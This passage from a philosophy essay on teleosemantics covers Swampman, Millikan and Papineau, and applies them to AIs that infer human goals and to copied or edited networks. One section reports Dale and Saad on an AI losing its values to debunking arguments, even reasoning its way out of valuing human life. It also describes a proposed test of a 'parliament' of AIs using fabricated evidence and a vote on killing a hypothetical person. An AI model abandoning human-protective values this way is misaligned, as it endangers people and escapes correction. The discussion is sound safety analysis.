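History could also count against some of the values it explains. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments are similar. Their premises are that natural selection shaped our values and that selection doesn't track moral truth, and their conclusion is that those values are unjustified. Some, such as Sharon Street's and Richard Joyce's, apply to moral beliefs in general, while others apply only to particular values, such as the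 urge to punish wrongdoers or the view that humans matter more than other animals.

These arguments don't obviously apply to a taste for chocolate. Joan doesn't think liking chocolate is *correct*, so learning where the taste came from doesn't take away any reason she had for it. The arguments do apply to her belief that a thief deserves to suffer, if she has that belief only because vengeful ancestors were harder to rob. An AI that serves people's preferences can't ignore this, because people may prefer to give up values that turn out to have such origins.

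History seems able to help fix what a moral belief says without giving anyone a reason to agree with it. One could reply, using Millikan's theory, that if a belief is about whatever made beliefs of its kind useful, then "stealing is wrong" might be about the conditions for cooperation, which selection could have tracked quite well. But the same reasoning would support "strangers deserve less", since hostility to strangers presumably helped some groups too, and few people would conclude that this belief is true.

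### How far an AI should trust such arguments

An AI that infers goals from history would be unusually exposed to debunking arguments, because it collects the facts they depend on. Dale and Saad consider withholding these facts from an AI but think this would fail. The facts are scattered through any large body of text, and a capable system might notice that some were missing and wonder why someone had removed them. An AI whose job is to study human origins would also need these facts to do it.

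Training the AI to accept every debunking argument would be worse, since it could quickly lose the values its designers gave it. Training it to accept only good ones is hard. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns to reject prejudice against other species because it comes from tribal instincts. The AI might then reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. They don't expect inverse reinforcement learning to solve this by itself, because experts disagree about which responses are right and there is little good reasoning for a system to learn from.

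They conclude that it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much, because responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly wouldn't make a dangerous one safe. They also want people to be able to correct the AI. They suggest that one way to get both is a "parliament" of AIs with different moral outlooks that can act only when most or all of its members agree. To test it, researchers could give the members fabricated evidence of a suspicious evolutionary origin for our belief that early death is bad. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes no. The proposal is an untested sketch, and it would help only if the members didn't all fall for the same arguments.

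Dale and Saad mostly set aside a drawback of caution. If an AI had learned its values from people a few centuries ago and was slow to change them, it would have been slow to stop accepting slavery. They would presumably answer that people could correct this mistake later, whereas an AI that had wrongly reasoned its way out of valuing human life might not leave anyone to correct it. This answer is persuasive for very powerful systems, but less so for an assistant that can do little harm either way.

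The best case for using history is that it can be useful evidence of a person's goals, even if it isn't decisive and even if teleosemantics is false. Suppose a phone app has rewarded Joan at unpredictable intervals until she checks it every few minutes. Her behaviour suggests that she values it highly, and if asked, she may say that she enjoys it. The record of what reinforced the habit gives the AI a reason to doubt both. That doesn't justify deleting the app, but the AI could show her the record and ask whether she wants to carry on. If she thinks about it and says yes, her answer should normally count for more than how the habit began.

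This works because Joan can consider the evidence and reply. Someone with advanced dementia might not be able to, so an AI caring for them would have to rely much more on what they used to choose and why. If someone had no past, the AI could rely only on what they do and say now.

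## Swampman: a person with no history

If having thoughts depends on having the right past, a creature with no past has no thoughts, however intelligently it behaves. Donald Davidson imagined such a creature in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices anything odd.

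Davidson still thought there was a difference. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. When he makes the sound "house", it means nothing, because he didn't learn it from anyone who was talking about houses. Davidson's theory made the content of a person's thoughts depend on what that person had interacted with, not on evolutionary history.

Christopher Boorse had already used a similar case in 1976, and Millikan's 1984 book included an exact double that forms from randomly moving molecules. Millikan concluded that the double would have no beliefs, hopes or fears, because its evolutionary history would be wrong. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan points out that Swampman lacks two kinds of history, since he has no ancestors and has had no childhood. Davidson was concerned with the missing childhood, and Millikan more with the missing ancestors.

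### The argument and its stronger form

Davidson accepted that Swampman has no thoughts. Many other philosophers find this incredible, and they use the case against historical theories:

1. When Swampman forms, he is physically just as Davidson was a moment earlier.
2. Davidson's mental states at that moment had content. He believed, for example, that he was near a swamp.
3. If two people are physically exactly alike and in the same surroundings, and one has states with content, so does the other.
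4. So Swampman's states have content.
5. Swampman has no selection history.
6. So selection history is not needed for content.

Teleosemanticists usually dispute the third premise, and an analogy of Davidson's helps them. Two people's skin could be in exactly the same condition although only one of them is sunburned, because the sun caused only one of the burns. So what a present condition counts as can depend partly on its past. But the analogy doesn't show that beliefs depend on their past in this way, and a doctor would treat both burns the same way.

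The intuition against teleosemantics is stronger for some thoughts than for others. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, imagines a Swampman who is Papineau's double. One might doubt that he could think about Papineau's wife or Nelson's Column, since he has never had contact with either. But it seems odd to deny that he can tell the water he is standing in is wet, or that the bank would be a better place to sit.

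A stronger version of the argument is based on consciousness. Many philosophers think that what someone experiences depends only on the physical state of their body at the time. If so, and if Davidson was having an experience of red, Swampman has one too, and it presumably seems to him that something is red. Such an experience presents the world as being a certain way, and it is inaccurate if nothing red is there. So Swampman would have at least one state with content.

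According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemanticists have two replies. Dretske denied that experience depends only on the body's present physical state, so on his view Swampman might have no experiences even though his brain is just like Davidson's. Neander and Papineau held instead that a being could be conscious even if none of its states were about anything. This is easier to believe of a dull ache than of seeing a red wall. Dretske's reply has a different problem, because it implies that Swampman might feel nothing while screaming in apparent pain.

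### Water without H2O

Neander thought that our intuitions about Swampman come from a habit of inferring a thing's function from the way it looks. We acquire this habit because, in nature, anything as intricately organised as an eye is a product of selection. She thought it misleads us about Swampman's eyes, and in the same way about his thoughts. One could accept this about his eyes but still find it hard to believe about his thoughts, especially if he is conscious.

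Millikan and Neander also explained how a Swampman with thoughts could be impossible even though we can easily imagine one. In 1700, people could easily have imagined water that wasn't H2O. But water is H2O, so an imaginary liquid with another composition, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam called XYZ, wouldn't be water even if it looked and tasted the same. Similarly, if thoughts are states with a certain kind of history, Swampman himself might be possible, but what we imagine in his head would only resemble thought.

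But unlike the hidden nature of water, which is inside it, the alleged hidden nature of thought is in the past. Defenders reply that biology already has historical kinds. An exact copy of Joan's daughter that formed by chance wouldn't be Joan's daughter.

Millikan develops this reply with the idea of a "real kind", a group whose members resemble one another for a good reason, so we can learn about most of them by studying a few. Samples of gold are alike because they have the same inner structure. Frogs are alike because they inherit copies of the same genes and because selection keeps removing harmful variations. Davidson belongs to one real kind with Swampman, because they have exactly the same inner structure, and to another with Joan, because they are members of the same species. It doesn't follow that Joan and Swampman belong to any one real kind.

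One could object that human beings have a salivation reflex, so Davidson probably has one, so Swampman probably has one too. Millikan accepts this inference but thinks it works only because the story makes Swampman a copy of a particular human. Nothing in nature connects him with the rest of us. Chance could also have produced something that differed from him by one molecule, or by two, and so on up to an elephant or the Eiffel Tower. Millikan argues that without descent, we have no principled way to decide which of these a science of human psychology should cover.

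For the same reason, Swampman is neither tall nor short, since he belongs to no group with an average height. If his brain would make a good soup for cannibals, then being made into soup is as much its function as thinking is.

But if Swampman broke a leg, a doctor could treat him successfully using a textbook on human bones, and she would have good reason to rely on it if she knew how closely he resembled Davidson. Millikan could answer that the book would be useless for most things that lightning might produce. This seems right, but it is a better reason to deny that Swampman is *human* than to deny that he can think. Perhaps thinkers are alike in how they work now, as samples of gold are alike in their atomic structure, and need no shared history.

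Millikan takes seriously the worry that the dispute is only about words. In William James's example of a verbal dispute, campers walk round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps its belly towards them. They have gone round the squirrel in the sense that they have been north, east, south and west of it, but not in the sense that they have been behind it. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which sense is right, because both fit almost every ordinary case of going round something. Real thinkers likewise have both the right history and the right present abilities, whereas Swampman has only the abilities. Millikan's account of kinds is meant to show that the dispute is about more than words.

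### Whose wife is he thinking of?

Millikan argues separately that Swampman's present dispositions are not enough to give his thoughts definite objects. Suppose he has a certain thought whenever he sees Davidson's wife. The thought isn't about her just because she triggers it, since he may have the same thought when he sees her sister in the garden one evening. He also has a thought he would express with the word "molybdenum", though he may never encounter any molybdenum or do anything with the thought.

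Since Swampman's actual encounters may mislead us, we have to ask what he *would* think in other situations. But there are too many possible situations, and we have to decide which ones count. If someone in Australia looks just like Davidson's wife, should we include situations in which that person lives next door? If Swampman is short-sighted, can we give him glasses, or an electron microscope? Can we test his thoughts about rabbits in a park full of mechanical ones? We might count only normal conditions, but then we have to say what makes them normal. For Davidson, we could look at the conditions in which he learned to recognise things, but we can't do this for Swampman because he hasn't learned to recognise anything.

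This is the disjunction problem again. It seriously challenges the claim that Swampman is thinking about one particular woman, but it is weaker evidence that he has no thoughts at all. Someone could say that his thoughts are less definite than Davidson's, just as the frog's signal may be less definite than Joan's thought about food.

### Would it be wrong to eat Swampman?

Papineau writes in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001) that a student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, made him change his mind about the case. Papineau had been willing to say that Swampman has no beliefs. Sundt-Ohlsen asked whether it would then be all right to kill Swamppeople for meat. Papineau thought of replying that they would still be conscious, but most people who eat beef think that cows are conscious too. On the usual view, killing a person is worse than killing a cow because people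 have plans and relationships, which require states with content.

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had raised a similar problem. Suppose Joan can no longer form certain beliefs, and surgeons plan to restore this ability with a silicon implant. Overnight, a replica of the implant forms by chance in the laboratory. The surgeons use it by mistake, and it works perfectly. If Joan found out, it would be absurd for her to complain that the implant had the wrong history.

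Papineau replies that we care about the role beliefs play, meaning what typically causes them and what they lead us to do. According to teleosemantics, the states that play this role in the actual world have a selection history. In an imaginary world, states without one might play the same role, and we would care about them just as much. Similarly, someone dying of thirst in an alien desert would drink XYZ, an imaginary liquid that plays the role of water but isn't H2O, and this doesn't refute the chemical claim that water is H2O. So Swampman may well have beliefs, and it would be wrong to eat him, but that doesn't refute a theory of what beliefs are in the actual world.

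This reply makes *real* Swamppeople a threat. In 2001 Papineau thought a theory could survive a few exceptions if it was useful enough, but by 2016 he held that if a Swampman existed, teleosemantics would be false. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, recasts the objection so that it doesn't need an imaginary creature, and Porter argued in 2020 that some actual cases are like Swampman. New mutations illustrate the difficulty. The first kimu that climbed towards red had its new brain state before selection could favour that state for anything. A defender could say that the state had no content yet, or that it inherited a function from older parts of the brain, but would have to give such an answer for every useful novelty.

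Sebastián argued in 2017 that the reply faces a problem even if there are no real cases, as long as we can't rule them out. Papineau's view seems to make the nature of Joan's beliefs depend on whether lightning has ever produced a thinker on some distant planet. Papineau could accept this, since chemists would also have had to revise their view of water if half the world's lakes had turned out to contain XYZ.

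Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argued in 2002 that Papineau's position collapses into analytical functionalism, the view that to have a belief is to have a state that plays the belief role. If Swampman has beliefs because his states play that role, it isn't clear why Joan's history should matter to whether she has them. Papineau had already said that whether Swampman has beliefs depends on how we use the word "belief". We could reserve it for states like ours, or use it for whatever plays the role. Either way, selected states play the role in the actual world, which he considers the important claim. But this claim is weaker than the one teleosemantics began with, because it leaves open whether history makes anything a belief.

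Peter Schulte pressed this point in 2020. Water is the liquid that covers 71% of the Earth, but covering the Earth isn't what makes it water. Being H2O is a better candidate because it explains why water behaves as it does. Selection history doesn't seem to explain how Joan's beliefs work now. Their present physical properties explain that, and a Swamp-Joan's states would have the same properties.

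Papineau replied that Schulte's focus is too narrow, because what unites a natural kind needn't be inside its members. On this later view, shared histories of selection make representational systems a single kind, and Swampman would be a fake representer, as XYZ would be fake water. Papineau admits that this history may add little to our understanding of how such systems work now. It does help explain why there are so many of them. But Schulte wanted to know what makes any one state a representation, and it is less clear that history explains that.

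Schulte suggested another way history could matter. Perhaps we ordinarily think that someone who judges falsely has fallen short of a standard, and selection explains where that standard comes from. Papineau doubts this. If the standard is about what we really *ought* to believe, it can't come from a function. If it is only a convention, like not wearing socks with sandals, we can have it without selection.

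### Why Dennett won't play

Dennett refuses to take the example seriously. He compares such stories to laboratory experiments in which researchers change one factor and keep everything else the same. The Swampman story removes history, but we measure the result by intuition, which is hard to control. He asks whether a cow's offspring would be a shark if it were atom for atom like one, and expects a biologist to take the question as a joke.

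Millikan agrees that there are no swampmen, and adds that there are no *apparent* ones either, because nothing behaves rationally even for a while unless selection played some part in producing it. The end of *On Swampkinds* half-seriously questions whether Swampman is even possible. Molecules such as haemoglobin won't form just because the right parts collide. Physics might allow a body's decay to run in reverse, but then Swampman would run backwards too, with memories of what he was about to do.

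Such remarks make it reasonable not to expect to meet Swampman, but they don't answer the argument, which is about what content consists in, not how likely the lightning strike is. It is also odd that Dennett needs to dismiss the case, since Swampman counts as a believer by Dennett's own predictive test and so poses no problem for the theory.

### Functions without a selection history

Some philosophers avoid the problem by explaining content in terms of what a creature can do now, whatever its history. On a view called success semantics, a desire is for the outcome that it typically leads to and that then ends the desire. The truth conditions of beliefs then depend on desires, much as in Papineau's theory. Swampman's thirst makes him drink, and drinking ends it, so he wants to drink. His belief that there is water in the jug will help him get a drink only if the jug contains water.

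Others still explain content by function but give up the claim that functions come from selection. On Nanay's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's heart therefore has the function of pumping from its first beat. If a state in his brain carries the information that the ground to his left is solid, and carrying it would help him survive, the state represents solid ground. Nanay applies this account only to the representations that guide action most directly, so it doesn't cover more abstract beliefs, such as views about philosophy.

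But many things *would* be useful without being functions. It would help Swampman if his hair repelled mosquitoes, but that isn't a function of hair. Nanay can limit the theory to possibilities close enough to the actual world, but he then has to say which ones are close enough. This again raises Millikan's questions about glasses and mechanical rabbits.

Piccinini's theory uses a little more history. It identifies a trait's function with its regular contribution to goals such as survival, reproduction and helping relatives. Whether a contribution is regular depends on a population, which may include past members, so the theory's implications for Swampman depend on who else is in his population. If he is the only member, his heart hasn't regularly done anything when he first appears. If he counts as one of us because his body is like ours, his heart has a function at once because of what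 other people's hearts have done.

In 2019 Garson argued that the main theories of function that claim to do without history all rely on it. Some appeal to what is typical of a species. But if a disease blinded nearly everyone tomorrow, blindness would be typical, and we could count it as a malfunction only by including earlier generations in the average. Others appeal to what helps an organism in its natural habitat, but a habitat is natural for a species because the species has lived there. Still others identify a part's function with what it contributes to a larger system, and Garson thinks they need history to explain when the part is malfunctioning.

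If Garson is right, many of Millikan's rivals also have trouble with Swampman, who has no natural habitat and no earlier generations. But this doesn't show that functions need a history of *selection*, because a species can live somewhere for a long time without selection favouring a particular trait there.

### A sum written in gas

Someone who wants Swampman to have thoughts may have to accept that stranger things have meaning too. Abram Demski's blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* starts from the idea that a thing means whatever it has been optimised to reflect. Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some process, such as natural selection or a person's planning, shaped it to achieve a result. It is structurally optimised if we can predict many of its features by assuming that it achieves the result well, whatever its origin. Davidson's brain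 was optimised in both senses, but Swampman's is optimised only structurally.

The universe contains so much gas, constantly moving into new arrangements, that some of it will presumably spell out "1+1=2" somewhere for an instant. If structure is enough for meaning, that arrangement means that one plus one equals two. Assuming that somebody wrote a sum also works very well for predicting this patch of gas at this moment, although we predict gas in general much better by assuming that it moves at random. Demski concludes that we can rely on structure, in which case Swampman has thoughts but the gas means something too, or on history, in which case Swampman has no thoughts and the gas means nothing.

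James Diacoumis, whose comment had prompted the post, objected that the structural option is no longer teleosemantics. No process has optimised Swampman's thoughts, he argued, and if we are only saying that it is useful to describe them *as if* one had, we have gone back to Dennett's intentional stance. Demski replied that the label may not fit but the important insight still holds. This is doubtful, because the structural option allows accidental matches to determine meaning. Demski had argued against this in an earlier post, *Teleosemantics!*, saying that a symbol's meaning can't simply be whatever it fits best, since accidental matches seem to have little to do with being about something.

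Diacoumis prefers to say that a state has content if it has a producer and a consumer that play the right causal roles, whether or not selection shaped them. Since Swampman has both and the gas doesn't, we can accept that he has thoughts without accepting that there is a sum in the gas. Diacoumis admits that it may then be hard to say which system counts as the consumer. In a real animal, we can use history to pick out the system that a signal helped. In Swampman, the signal that leads him to the bank also affects his heartbeat and posture, and none of these effects has yet helped anything to persist.

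### How soon could he have thoughts?

Swampman begins to acquire a past as soon as he opens his eyes. Davidson said that Swampman needs only time to build up a causal history. Demski suggests that Swampman's thoughts might be meaningless at first but that his brain would quickly improve them as he looked around. The sum in the gas falls apart at once, so it can't build up a history.

How long Swampman would take to acquire mental states depends on the theory. On Dretske's account, he can want water immediately, as a newborn mammal can want milk, but he has no beliefs until he has learned something. This is a strange result, because he already appears to be discussing philosophy.

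It's also unclear when his learning would begin, since he can already do everything Davidson could. If he sees a jug and drinks from it, the reward doesn't create a new habit, though it may keep an existing one from fading. If we adapt Griffiths's test for recent selection, Swampman's habit of reaching for jugs would get a function once it had lasted longer than it would have without the reward, which might take days or weeks.

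Other thoughts would take longer. He might soon have thoughts about jugs, but his molybdenum thought might never get any content of its own. Millikan would say that even a lifetime of experience wouldn't give his thoughts content, because on her view evolution determines what our learning mechanisms are supposed to do with experience. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so nothing in him is supposed to learn, and nothing makes one change in his brain count as learning and another as damage. Theorists such as Garson, who think that learning can create functions by itself, don't have to accept this conclusion.

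All these answers imply that Swampman's states could gain content without any noticeable change in what he can do. Anyone who found it incredible that he had no thoughts when he first appeared will hardly be reassured that he gains them soon afterwards.

### Chance-made, copied and edited networks

The same question arises for artificial networks, which are much easier to duplicate than people. The agent discussed earlier learned to run right because there was always a coin at the right-hand end of the level. The table shows how other networks could come to have exactly or nearly its weights, and whether each would have a relevant history if training counts as selection.

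| Network | Why its weights are as they are | Does it have a history of selection? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Coins brought reward | Yes |
| Random, never tested | Chance | No |
| Random, kept because it got coins | Chance, then someone's choice | Yes, from that choice onwards |
| Copy of the trained network | The original had those weights | Yes, through the original |
| Trained, then edited for a purpose | Training, then an engineer's plan | Yes, partly through the engineer |
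| Trained, then changed by accident | Training, then chance | Yes, except for the changed part |

In principle, a network's random starting weights could match those that training would have produced. If a network had a million weights and each could take any of 256 values, the chance of getting a particular set would be one in a number about 2.4 million digits long. But if it did happen, the untrained network would be the machine equivalent of Swampman. It would play exactly like the trained one, although coins had never influenced its weights.

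Suppose instead that an engineer generates many small random networks, tests them and keeps the one that gets the most coins. Its weights arose by chance, but the engineer kept it because of how well it collected coins. It therefore has the beginnings of a selection history, though a single round of testing would do little to settle what each of its inner states is for.

Swampman resembles Davidson by coincidence, so changing Davidson's brain would have made no difference to what formed in the swamp. But if a network's weights had been different, its copy's weights would have been different too. Animals inherit functions through copied genes, and a network can plausibly inherit them through a copied file. Loading a network also copies its weights, so if copying erased history, a trained network would lose its functions every time it ran. By the same reasoning, if a machine had scanned Davidson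 and built a duplicate, the duplicate's states could have content even though Swampman's didn't.

In an edited network, a part's function depends on why the part is as it is. If an engineer strengthens a connection to make the agent notice coins, the change gets its purpose from her plan, which has its own history. Teleosemanticists can say the same about an implant that a surgeon designs for Joan. If the engineer mistypes a number, the changed weight has no function at first, even if it happens to improve the agent's play. It could acquire one if she noticed the improvement and kept the weight for that reason, or if further training kept it because it improved play.

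An engineer who had only the weights couldn't tell the trained network from its copy or from one that formed by chance. Someone who thinks content should help explain what a system does now will see this as an objection to historical theories. A teleosemanticist can reply that we can't tell a real banknote from a perfect forgery by looking, though only the real one came from the bank.

### What does Swampman want?

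Suppose Swampman walks out of the swamp and meets the AI that infers people's goals. He asks for a glass of water and a lift home to his wife.

An AI that relied only on history would look for Swampman's ancestors, his childhood and whatever had reinforced his habits. Finding none, it would conclude that he wants nothing and that his request is meaningless noise. If the AI relied on his present structure instead, it would examine his brain and behaviour, find no difference from Davidson's, and conclude that he wants everything Davidson wanted.

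On Millikan's theory, the first AI is right. But it would surely be wrong to leave Swampman thirsty, just as it would be wrong to eat him. If Papineau is right that our moral concern depends on the role a state plays, even designers who accept Millikan's theory shouldn't use it to decide whom the AI helps. The second AI does much better with the water but has more trouble with the wife, because Swampman has never married anyone, and Millikan would say that nothing in his head picks out Davidson's wife over a perfect lookalike. In practice, the AI could take him to Davidson's house and see whether he is satisfied.

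Now suppose the AI also has a complete record of Davidson's life. If milk once made Davidson so ill that he could never drink it again, the AI can predict that Swampman will refuse milk too. The illness isn't part of Swampman's past, but it's still strong evidence about him because it explains the wiring he happens to share with Davidson. So an AI that understood the wiring completely wouldn't need the record to predict what either man would do.

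In practice, nobody can understand a brain that well without considering how it came about. Papineau compares this with working out how an unfamiliar machine operates. In principle we could do it by observation alone, but unless we think about what the parts are *for*, we can't separate their important effects from their incidental ones. History is therefore useful to the AI, but that doesn't show that content consists in history. The Swampman case separates these two claims. If content consists in history, then even after the AI had correctly predicted everything both men would do in the next minute, there would be a further fact that only one of them wanted a drink.

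An AI that relies on a network's training history could also mispredict its behaviour if the network has been edited. Suppose an engineer reverses a connection in the coin-seeking agent, so that a state that used to make it run right makes it run left instead. The agent's training record is unchanged, and on a theory like Millikan's, the state may still be for reaching the coin on the right. But an AI that used the record to predict the agent's next move would wrongly expect it to run right.
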